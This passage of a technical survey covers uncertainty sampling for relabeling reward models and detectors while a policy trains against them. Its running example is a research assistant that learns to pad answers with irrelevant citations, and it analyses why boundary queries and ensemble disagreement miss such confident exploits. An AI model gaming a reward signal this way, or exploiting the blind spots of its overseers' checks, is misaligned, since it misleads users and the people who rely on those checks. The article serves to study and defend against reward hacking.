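# Uncertainty Sampling for Relabeling When an Optimizing Policy Produces the Borderline Examples

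## The relabeling loop and how uncertainty sampling chooses its questions

Uncertainty sampling is a method for choosing which examples people should label when unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. A model scores every unlabeled example, people label the ones it is least sure about, and the model trains again on the enlarged set of labels. Researchers have used the method since the 1990s to build text classifiers cheaply. It is now also used to train language models, where the scoring model supplies the reward for a second system. That system writes many of the examples itself, and its training pushes it toward whatever the scoring model rewards.

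The scoring model is a *concept detector*, a trained model that scores whether an input falls under some concept. Examples include spam filters, reward models (which score how good an answer is), and probes (small classifiers that read another model's internal activations). The *policy* is the system that training optimizes, here against the detector's score.

### Why a goal in fixed words still depends on a detector

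Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each of a very large number of outputs, which a written goal cannot provide by itself. People could not rate that many outputs, so developers collect a modest set of human judgments and train a detector to supply the rest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. A neural network learned a reward function from the comparisons, and the policy trained against that function. The reward function changed every time new comparisons came in, while the task description stayed the same.

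When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward function captured only part of the goal, and the policy sometimes found odd ways to satisfy that part. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys repeated endlessly. The early labels covered behavior that the policy no longer produced. Retraining the reward function on newer comparisons fixes this, but it makes the effective goal depend on which examples happened to get labeled along the way.

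Suppose a company runs a research assistant that answers questions from documents, and it wants every answer to satisfy the concept "this answer is supported by its sources". The team labels a few thousand answers and trains a detector that outputs the probability that an answer qualifies. Well-supported answers in the labeled set tend to have more citations, so the detector gives some credit for citations even when they are irrelevant. The team then trains the assistant's policy against the detector, and the policy learns to add references to real documents that have no bearing on the claims. The wording of the concept has not changed, and nobody on the team would accept these answers if they checked the references.

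### One retraining round

The team notices that scores are rising faster than quality, and it decides to relabel. A *retraining round* then goes as follows.

1. The current policy answers a batch of questions.
2. The answers enter the *pool*, the set of unlabeled examples from which queries come. The pool may also hold *natural examples*, which arose without optimization against the detector (answers by human staff, say). The padded answers are *policy-made examples*, because the policy produced them while training against the detector.
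3. The detector scores the pool, and a selection rule picks a batch. Uncertainty sampling takes it from the *query band*, the range of scores around the decision boundary.
4. People, or another model acting as judge, label the batch against the fixed wording.
5. The team refits the detector, usually on the old and new labels together.
6. The policy trains against the refitted detector, and its new answers open the next round.

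Christiano and colleagues ran this loop as three simultaneous processes, sending trajectories to the human, comparisons to the reward function and updated rewards back to the policy. Other systems implement only part of it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generates responses, predicts their rewards with error bars, selects a pair for each prompt, has a language model judge the pair and retrains the reward model. The responses come from 30 fixed open-weight models, so the sixth step is missing and no policy adapts to the detector inside the loop. In the citation case the policy does adapt, and the labels that come back depend heavily on the fraction of the query band that the policy produced, called the *policy share*.

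### Formulas for uncertainty

Suppose the detector assigns probability $p(y \mid x)$ to label $y$ for example $x$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be its most probable and second most probable labels. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, list three common measures, which in their usual form are:

- **Least confidence:** $1 - p(y_1 \mid x)$. Query the examples where it is largest.
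- **Margin:** $p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$. Query the examples where it is smallest.
- **Entropy:** $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$. Query the examples where it is largest.

With only two labels, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank answers in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability is from one half. An answer that the detector scores at 0.55 has a least-confidence value of 0.45, a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. For an answer scored at 0.90, the values are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.47 bits. All three rules send the 0.55 answer to the labeler first.

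With three labels (supported, partly supported, unsupported), the rules can select different answers. Suppose one answer has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin selects the first because its top two labels are tied. Least confidence and entropy select the second, whose probability is spread over all three labels.

Committee disagreement works differently. The team trains several detectors on the same task, varying the random starting point or resampling the labels, and queries the examples on which they differ most. With $K$ detectors whose predictions are $p_1(x), \dots, p_K(x)$ and average $\bar p(x)$, a simple measure is the variance

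$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, so for them a query is a pair of answers. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A borderline case is a pair with nearly equal rewards, so its predicted preference is near one half. Rewards of 2.1 and 2.0 give a probability of about 0.52, while 2.1 and −1.0 give about 0.96. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on querying near-ties, which it treats as the most ambiguous and therefore informative pairs. Being borderline is a property of the pair, so two heavily padded answers that both earn very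 high rewards can form a borderline query.

### Doubt that more labels remove, and doubt that they do not

A detector may give a score of 0.5 because it was trained on too few similar examples, or because it was trained on plenty and their labels split evenly. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty from inherent randomness is called *aleatoric*. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels exactly, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of that distribution, which should shrink as data accumulate. In the citation case, an answer about maritime law may get a middling score only because the labeled set contains no maritime law. Careful labelers might never agree on how to label an answer that says "generally" where its source says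 "in most of the cases we examined".

Least confidence, margin and entropy cannot tell these answers apart. A committee can, at least in principle. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a measure called information gain, which subtracts the noise that each detector already expects. For a committee it comes to

$$H\bigl(\bar p(x)\bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\bigl(p_k(x)\bigr),$$

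where $H$ is entropy. If two detectors both predict 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the gain is zero, because they agree that the case is a coin flip. If one predicts 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but the gain is about 0.71 bits and a label would help to settle which detector is right.

How much uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on modeling choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a survey and comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, makes the common assumption that the reward is deterministic and all the randomness is in the comparison label. Under that assumption, all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by definition. Other researchers put noise in the reward and get a different split. *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, says that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the definitions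 and the class of models. It also depends on what the detector can see, since *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A citation detector that reads the answer but not the cited documents will stay uncertain whether a reference is padding, however many labels it gets. Access to the documents could resolve much of that uncertainty.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the sharper claim that whether data can remove a given doubt depends on where the data come from. The proof uses a hidden fair coin and two places to collect labels, A and B. Labels from A are random and unrelated to the coin, while labels from B equal it. A single label from B removes all the uncertainty about B, which no number of labels from A can reduce. In a noisy version where a fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from B, $n$ samples remove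 almost none of that uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/n$. A team can therefore use its entire labeling budget on uncertain examples without reducing the doubt it cares about.

Young also describes two idealized training regimes in which disagreement among committee members is a poor measure of uncertainty. In one, the disagreement shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains, and in the other it reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Real training probably falls between the two, so committee disagreement is a rough measure of a detector's uncertainty.

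### From news headlines to reward models

Lewis and Gale (1994) named uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort Associated Press headlines into ten rare categories, each covering at most half a percent of the roughly 319,000 training titles. A random sample of a few hundred might contain no positive examples. Their classifier started from three positives and then requested four labels at a time, aiming for two titles with a probability just above 0.5 and two just below. With under 1,000 labels, it usually performed as well as a classifier trained on 100,000 or more randomly sampled labels, and in some cases it needed only 1/500 as many labels. They credited the related idea of query by committee to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky.

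Some earlier learning algorithms created artificial examples for a teacher to label. Lewis and Gale preferred to select from existing text, partly because they expected that people could not interpret text an algorithm had made up. Journalists had written all the examples in their pool, with no classifier in mind. In the relabeling loop, the examples sent for labeling are again machine-made, but they are now written in fluent prose.

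Uncertainty sampling has held up reasonably well on fixed datasets. In *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, Lu, Li and Lin (2023) compared 17 selection strategies and found uncertainty sampling competitive on most datasets, while more than half of the strategies showed no significant advantage over random choice. The gains were often small. On a heart-disease dataset, accuracy averaged over the labeling budget was 81.6% with uncertainty sampling and 80.5% with random sampling. These tests measure efficiency on a static pool and don't consider that selecting data this way also changes the loss that training in effect minimizes.

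Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to select queries while optimizing a policy. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed to a human, and kept those on which the predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than random queries. They measured how well the policy performed on the true reward, but did not test the detector separately on natural and policy-made examples.

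*RewardUQ* catalogs several uses of uncertainty in reward modeling. Some developers penalize or discard uncertain rewards so that the policy gains less from exploiting them. Others use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label, either to improve the reward model or to improve the policy more directly. *RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating uncertainty, including committees of small networks on top of a shared language model, and none was consistently best. The size and prior training of the underlying model mattered most. The comparison used static benchmarks and left out reinforcement learning, so it gives little indication of how the estimates behave once a policy is optimized against the reward model.

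At larger scale, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds a small uncertainty component to a reward model of about nine billion parameters and uses its estimates to choose which responses go to human raters. The case for selecting by uncertainty is weaker than its popularity suggests. *LEMUR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with several objectives, reports only a modest gain from picking the highest-entropy pairs over picking at random. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain pairs improved fine-tuned models by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. The two methods performed about equally for reward models. Rules that selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality did much better for fine-tuning, apparently because models learn more from a clear contrast than from responses of similar quality.

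*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) comes closer to the full loop because its pairs come from the current policy as it trains. It found no consistent advantage over random selection, at about 20 times the running time, on models of up to seven billion parameters. But its "uncertainty-based" rule first picks prompts on which the policy's answers have high entropy, then pairs with a *large* difference in implied reward. That is close to the opposite of querying near-ties, so the result bears only indirectly on sampling from the query band.

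*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats query selection as a problem of experimental design, where each comparison should make the estimated reward more accurate. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) target only the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. This is a sensible way to save labeling effort for a team that only wants a better policy, but it also ties the labels more closely to the direction in which the policy is changing.

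## Where an optimizing policy's outputs fall relative to the decision boundary

Uncertainty sampling sends a policy's outputs to labelers only when they score within a query band around the detector's decision boundary. How many outputs fall in the band depends on how the team turns the detector's score into a reward and how strongly the policy optimizes it. If the reward is only pass or fail, the policy gains little by scoring well past the threshold, so its outputs collect in the band. If the reward is the score itself, stronger optimization moves outputs into the band and then past it, further onto the passing side.

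### When the reward is pass or fail

In a well-studied model of the pass/fail case, people take the place of the trained policy and adapt to a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could select applicants by the number of books in their homes, but parents who hear about the rule can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

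In the model, the school publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs $+1$ for accept and $-1$ for reject. An applicant with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and picks the $y$ that maximizes

$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant. If staying put takes no effort, an applicant whom the classifier already accepts changes nothing. A rejected applicant finds the accepted point $y$ that takes the least effort to reach, moves there if the effort is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. When bigger changes take more effort, that point lies right at the boundary, so everyone who moves ends up there.

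Suppose the research assistant's answers start out spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, and the detector passes any answer that scores 0.5 or above. The assistant gets a reward of 2 when an answer passes and a penalty of 5 per unit for raising its score, so it will raise a score by up to 0.4 to pass. The 40% of answers that started between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore all move to 0.5. This increases the share of answers in a query band from 0.45 to 0.55 from 10% to 45%.

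A policy faces a reward like this when, for example, a team keeps only the answers that pass the detector as new training data. The penalty might result from a length limit, or it might be for departing from the policy's original behavior.

A trained language model won't follow the theory exactly. The applicants know the classifier and can hit the boundary precisely, but a policy samples its answers at random, so the same padding habit may produce a score of 0.46 on one question and 0.62 on the next. To pass reliably, a policy has to score somewhat above the threshold on average. Its scores are therefore more spread out than the applicants' and centered a little higher, and some still fall below the threshold. The labels also differ. Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against the true label an applicant has before any change, whereas a policy's answer has no earlier version, so a labeler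 judges it as written.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) combines strategic applicants with a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled. Applicants gain 1 from acceptance and lose utility in proportion to the distance they move, so they take the shortest route across the boundary if the loss is less than 1. Querying near the current boundary risks using labels on manipulated examples that teach the learner little, because the applicants who move also land there. The proposed algorithm queries only rejected cases, which nobody in the model has manipulated, and it keeps the large reduction in labels that active learning achieves without manipulation. The proof covers linear classifiers and uniformly distributed features. It includes no learning policy and no failed attempts, whereas a real policy would produce many failed attempts on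 the rejected side of the boundary.

### When the reward is the score itself

Reinforcement learning against a detector usually pays more for a higher score, so a policy that stops at the threshold gives up reward. What holds it back is typically a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

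$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

$\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the detector's score. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is weak and the optimization is strong.

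The best policy has a closed form, which Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, use in analyzing how cautious training affects later exploitation of a reward model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Statisticians call the form of $\pi^*$ an exponential tilt, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

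Suppose 97% of the starting policy's answers score 0.1, 2% score 0.5 and 1% score 0.9. The middle group is the query band. Setting $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the three shares by about 1.6, 12 and 90, and dividing each result by their total gives the new shares.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share at 0.1 | Share at 0.5 (query band) | Share at 0.9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.12 |
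| 0.4 | 88% | 5% | 7% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 9% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.90 |

As optimization strengthens, the share of the policy's outputs in the band rises and then falls. Under the tilt, stronger optimization makes an answer more likely while its score is above the policy's current average, and less likely once the average has passed it. A band at 0.5 is therefore fullest when the average score is 0.5, which happens here at $\beta \approx 0.175$. A team already tracks the average score, so it can use it as a rough check. If the average is well above the band, few of the policy's outputs are still in it.

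The band in this example never holds more than 9% of the answers, because the starting policy already produces enough high-scoring answers for the tilt to amplify directly. When high scores start out rarer, with 0.01% of the answers at 0.9 instead of 1% and the difference moved to 0.1, the band's share rises to about 50% at $\beta \approx 0.087$ before falling to 6% at $\beta = 0.05$. So a policy whose best exploits are initially very unlikely can produce mostly borderline answers for a long stretch of optimization.

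Real training only approximates the tilt. A policy cannot reinforce an answer that it never samples, so it may stay near the band for longer than the formula implies. The incentive to move further from the band also depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain. Reward models trained on comparisons output something closer to log-odds, which have no upper limit. On that scale, moving from a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 is worth slightly more than moving from 0.50 to 0.90, so the incentive does not fade as the probability approaches 1.

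### How much of the band the policy produced

The policy share of the band also depends on what else is in the pool. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy share of the pool, $b$ the fraction of policy-made examples that land in the band, and $a$ the fraction of natural examples that land there. In a pool of $N$ examples, the band contains $\varepsilon b N$ policy-made examples and $(1-\varepsilon) a N$ natural ones. Its policy share is therefore

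$$s = \frac{\varepsilon b}{\varepsilon b + (1-\varepsilon)a} .$$

Suppose 5% of the pool is policy-made, and 60% of those examples land in the band ($b = 0.6$), compared with 2% of the natural ones ($a = 0.02$). Then the policy-made share of the band is $s = 0.03/(0.03 + 0.019)$, or about 61%. A detector trained on ordinary text is confident about most ordinary text, so $a$ is small, and a small number of policy-made examples can take up most of the labeling budget. With these values of $a$ and $b$, they make up half the band when they are just over 3% of the pool.

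In the same pool, the policy's share of the band is quite different when the policy optimizes the raw score. The share is about 19% with $b$ at 9%, as at $\beta = 0.2$ in the table, and about 8% at $\beta = 0.1$. But if half the pool is policy-made, the share is about 63% even at $\beta = 0.1$, where few of the policy's outputs fall in the band. In the loop that Christiano and colleagues ran, the clips came from the policy's own behavior, so the share was 100% by construction.

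The formula assumes that the team labels the whole band or a random sample of it. If the team instead labels the most uncertain examples first, it will start with any cluster scored at exactly 0.5, and a small budget might then go entirely to the policy's answers.

When a reward model learns from comparisons, the band need not empty, because two high-scoring answers can form a borderline pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, 94% of the answers score 0.9, so about 87% of randomly drawn pairs are near-ties between two answers at 0.9. Labelers then see the strongest exploits, but only paired with each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that comparisons identify only differences in reward. In a linear reward model, a feature with the same value in both answers cancels out, so if both contain the same amount of padding, the label gives no information about whether padding deserves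 credit.

### The errors that no query reaches

When a detector scores one answer at a time, uncertainty sampling skips the exploits that work best. An answer with two irrelevant references might score 0.5 and go to a labeler, while one with a dozen might score 0.95 and go unreviewed as a *confident error*. The labels therefore mostly cover the policy's partial attempts. A later retraining round may lower the full exploit's score into the range sampled for labeling, but until then the policy keeps being rewarded for it.

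Confident errors can become common even if the detector's error rate at each score stays the same. Suppose 40% of the starting policy's answers that score 0.9 are padded and unsupported. These errors make up 0.4% of all its answers, so a random check of a few hundred would probably find one or two. The tilt depends only on the score, so the good and bad answers at 0.9 grow by the same factor and the error rate there stays at 40%. But at $\beta = 0.1$, these errors make up 37% of the optimized policy's answers. A score of 0.9 should mean a 10% error rate, and the team might well have confirmed that figure on natural examples, where padding is rare.

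Researchers studied confident errors well before anyone trained language models against reward models. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, call them "unknown unknowns", in contrast to the "known unknowns" about which a model is already unsure. They argue that uncertainty sampling and committee methods select exactly the wrong examples for finding these errors. Random checks hardly help when the class of interest is rare. Their example is hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, an inspector would have to check about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

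In one study, people on a crowdsourcing site were paid to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of pages from a random sample spread evenly over the range of scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors they found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. The study did not include uncertainty sampling as a comparison, which would have found more errors than the random sample, though all of them near the boundary.

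These workers resembled an optimizing policy in one respect, because the payment pushed them toward the classifier's largest mistakes. The errors they found were systematic, since a new model could learn to classify the pages they had submitted. That model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample did poorly on the workers' errors. This suggests that, in the relabeling loop, labels from one region of the score range may do little to fix errors in another. The experiment did not retrain the original classifier on the new examples or train a policy against it.

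*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an automated search for a model's confident errors. Its example is a classifier trained on images in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. If the classifier learns to go by color, it will confidently label a white dog as a cat. The search method takes the examples that a model confidently puts in one class and groups them by features and confidence. It then divides a budget of label queries between groups that have already yielded errors and groups it has barely tried. On the cat and dog images, it beat several simpler strategies, including one that queried the least confident examples in the same set.

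The method needs confident errors to cluster, and it needs features that can tell the clusters apart. If no such features exist, no algorithm will do better than blind search. A policy's exploits probably meet the first requirement, because training reinforces whatever worked before, so the same trick recurs. The second requirement is harder to meet. If the search uses only the answer's text, and a real but irrelevant reference looks just like a relevant one, answers padded with irrelevant references won't form a separate group. The errors in these experiments came from gaps in the training data or from a change of subject, such as training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books, and again no policy was searching for them.

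*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines the human and automated approaches. Its method learns simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, then shows them to crowd workers. This might suit exploits better than a search over individual examples, since a person who reads the rule "many references, therefore supported" can see the flaw in it.

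### Whether uncertainty estimates flag the exploits

A committee of detectors could in principle catch some confident errors, because its members can disagree about an answer whose average score is high. Whether it does depends on whether they make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for a panel of $J$ detectors. In the simplest version of their model, detector $j$ misjudges an answer by $c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all the detectors share and $u_j$ is specific to one of them. These parts are independent, and the $u_j$ all have the same variance. The variance of the panel's average error, and the expected disagreement (the variance across its scores), are then

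$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) .$$

The detectors' disagreement doesn't reflect their shared error $c$. If every detector learned from the same few thousand labels that citations indicate support, they will all overrate an answer padded with citations, and their scores will agree.

No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish a good answer from one that all the detectors overrate equally. If we added some amount $h(y)$ to each answer's true quality and subtracted the same amount from every detector's error on that answer, the scores would not change. The team therefore needs outside evidence or further assumptions.

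In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors are equally variable, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between any two, and about five sixths of the variance in the panel's average error is shared. Searching for answers with a high average score picks up shared and individual error in proportion to their variance, at least if the errors are roughly normal. Most of the overrating in the selected answers would then come from shared error, which causes no disagreement among the models. The true shared fraction may be lower, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

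Ensembles of detectors still help. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model produce 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems, then selected the highest-scoring answer to each. Averaging five detectors instead of using one reduced the overstatement and raised the accuracy of the selected answers by about 3 percentage points. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement was not detectably better than the plain average. They selected from a fixed batch of answers and did not train a policy, and the paper's guarantees do not extend to a policy that trains alongside its detectors.

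Sahoo and colleagues optimized a 14-billion-parameter language model against the average of three smaller reward models, starting from three versions that differed in how tightly earlier training had held them to a reference model. They checked the results on math problems with known answers. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 in the three runs, while their measure of cumulative damage from exploitation was 31, 43 and 146. Disagreement rose with the damage, which suggests that it was at least somewhat sensitive to the exploits. But between the second and third runs it rose by only 3% while the damage more than tripled, so a team monitoring disagreement alone would have noticed very little. The evidence is weak because there were only three conditions and because the paper describes the gap between proxy and true reward as mostly negative, which by its own definition means that the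 proxy gained less than the true reward did.

Tests on fixed data also suggest that a reward model's uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. *RewardUQ* counts a confident error when a reward model prefers the wrong one of two answers and its error bars for them do not overlap. Larger models gave diminishing returns on the paper's combined score for accuracy and confidence, which it attributes to greater overconfidence. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that a reward-model ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Optimization would presumably weaken that relationship further, since a policy gains most from answers that the reward model overrates.

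The most favorable recent result comes from Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which reduces the reward wherever an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or human ratings vary. In small grid-world tasks with simulated annotators, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the expected gap between the learned and true reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties. That may be reasonable when the bad rewards lie in places the ensemble has rarely visited or where raters are inconsistent, but it fails when errors are shared. For example, citation detectors that all give credit for irrelevant references would give a padded answer similar scores, and if the raters had also missed the problem, the method would leave the reward for that answer almost unchanged.

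## What the retrained detector is fitted to

The retrained detector depends on which answers people labeled as well as how they judged them. The labeled answers differ from natural examples because the pool contains the policy's answers and because the selection rule takes more from the query band than from the rest of the pool. Adding the policy's answers changes the mix of answers over which training reduces error, while querying near the boundary mostly changes how much each error counts.

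Let $p_{\text{nat}}$ and $p_{\text{pol}}$ be the distributions of natural and policy-made answers, and let $\varepsilon$ again be the policy share of the pool. The pool then has the distribution

$$p_{\text{pool}}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{nat}}(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{pol}}(x).$$

If the selection rule sends answer $x$ to a labeler with probability $U(x)$, and $\bar U$ is the average of $U$ over the pool, the labeled answers have the distribution

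$$p_{\text{lab}}(x) = \frac{U(x)}{\bar U}\,p_{\text{pool}}(x).$$

In the earlier example, the policy produced 5% of the answers in the pool and 61% of those in the band. Suppose the policy pads every answer, while one natural answer in a thousand is padded. Padding is then about 50 times as common in the pool as among natural answers, and about 12 times as common in the labeled set as in the pool.

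### Uncertainty sampling as descent on the error rate

Detectors usually train on a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, because the misclassification rate is very hard to minimize directly. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, prove that when such a detector trains on uncertain examples, those near its decision boundary, its updates move on average in a direction that reduces a slightly smoothed version of its misclassification rate.

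In this setup, a detector with parameters $\theta$ gives example $x$ a score $S(x,\theta)$ and predicts the label $y=+1$ if the score is positive and $y=-1$ otherwise. The training loss is $\ell = \psi(yS)$, where $\psi(s) = \log(1+e^{-s})$ gives the logistic loss. Examples arrive in a stream, and the rule requests a label for each with probability $q(S/r)$, where $q$ is a symmetric bump around zero and $r$ sets the width of the band. After each new label, the detector refits on all the labels so far.

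The blurred error rate is

$$Z_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(-yS(x,\theta)/r)\bigr],$$

where $Q$ rises from 0 to 1 across the band. A confident correct prediction counts as 0, a confident error counts as 1, and an example inside the band counts as something in between. As the band narrows, $Z_r$ approaches the ordinary misclassification rate. Theorem 8 of the paper states that for an example $z$ chosen by uncertainty sampling,

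$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta), \qquad \eta = \frac{-\psi'(0)\,Q_\infty\,r}{a_r(\theta)} .$$

Here $Q_\infty$ is the area under $q$, and $a_r(\theta)$ is the fraction of the stream that the rule sends for labeling. Since $\psi'(0)$ is negative for any reasonable loss, $\eta$ is positive and the two gradients point in the same direction.

The proof rests on the fact that a small shift of the boundary changes the error rate only through examples near the boundary, because only they change sides. Differentiating $Z_r$ therefore gives an average over the band:

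$$\nabla Z_r(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Q_\infty r}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(S/r)\,y\,\nabla S\bigr].$$

The average loss gradient over the queried examples is

$$\frac{1}{a_r(\theta)}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(S/r)\,\psi'(yS)\,y\,\nabla S\bigr].$$

If the band is narrow enough that the slope $\psi'$ equals $\psi'(0)$ throughout, the slope factors out of the average and leaves the same expectation. With random labeling, this expression would not include $q$, and the detector would follow the gradient of the ordinary smooth loss over the whole stream.

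It may seem odd that a full refit on old and new labels behaves like one gradient step on the newest example. The previous parameters already minimized the loss on the old labels, so at that point the old labels exert no net push. Mussmann and Liang write the refit as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - P_t^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_t,\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the average curvature of the total loss between the old and new parameters. More labels usually mean more curvature, so each new label moves the detector less. In the limit that the paper studies, the starting labels become a vanishing fraction of the total. A team that adds a few hundred labels to a few thousand old ones would see the detector move only part of the way.

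The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- Examples come from a fixed distribution, so it describes what happens within a retraining round, before the policy changes again.
- The scores are smooth, the inputs are bounded, and the rule accepts at least some examples.
- The loss is exactly linear near zero. A smoothed hinge loss meets this condition. The logistic loss does not, but it adds only a small error term that vanishes as the band narrows.
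- The band is small enough to fit inside the linear region.

The refitting formula and the convergence proof also assume a convex loss. This assumption holds for a probe or a linear layer trained on top of a frozen language model, but not for fine-tuning all the weights of a neural network. For a fully fine-tuned reward model, the result suggests the direction of training but does not guarantee where it ends.

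Even under these assumptions, a detector can settle at a poor local minimum of the error rate. Mussmann and Liang built a dataset of four clusters on which a straight boundary can settle at an error rate of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Uncertainty sampling could reach any of the four, depending on the two labels it started from, while minimizing the logistic loss on random samples gave about 20%. They also made 2,860 runs on 22 real datasets. Some runs beat training on the full dataset, but on most datasets uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most sizes of the starting set. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and the spread between runs.

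Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a simpler example of the same problem. The data lie on a line, with 45% in a large group at each end and 5% in each of two small groups between them. A small random starting sample will probably contain only points from the large groups. The first boundary then falls inside one of the small groups, and so does every later query. The detector confidently misclassifies the other small group and never queries it, so its error converges to 5%, although another threshold would achieve 2.5%. In the citation case, the overlooked group could be the answers with a dozen irrelevant references that the detector scores at 0.95.

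With high-dimensional data, querying near the boundary can also do worse than random labeling, even when every label is correct. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang prove this for logistic regression in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*. So the link to the error rate explains what uncertainty sampling is aimed at, but it is a weak reason to expect a better detector.

### Wider bands and other selection rules

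A narrow band is only one way to select uncertain examples. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, cover a wider range of rules by asking which loss would produce the same average training step if every example were labeled. If the rule labels $x$ with probability $U(\theta;x)$, the average gradient is $U\nabla\ell$. The *equivalent loss* $\tilde\ell$ is the function that satisfies

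$$\nabla_\theta\tilde\ell = U\,\nabla_\theta\ell .$$

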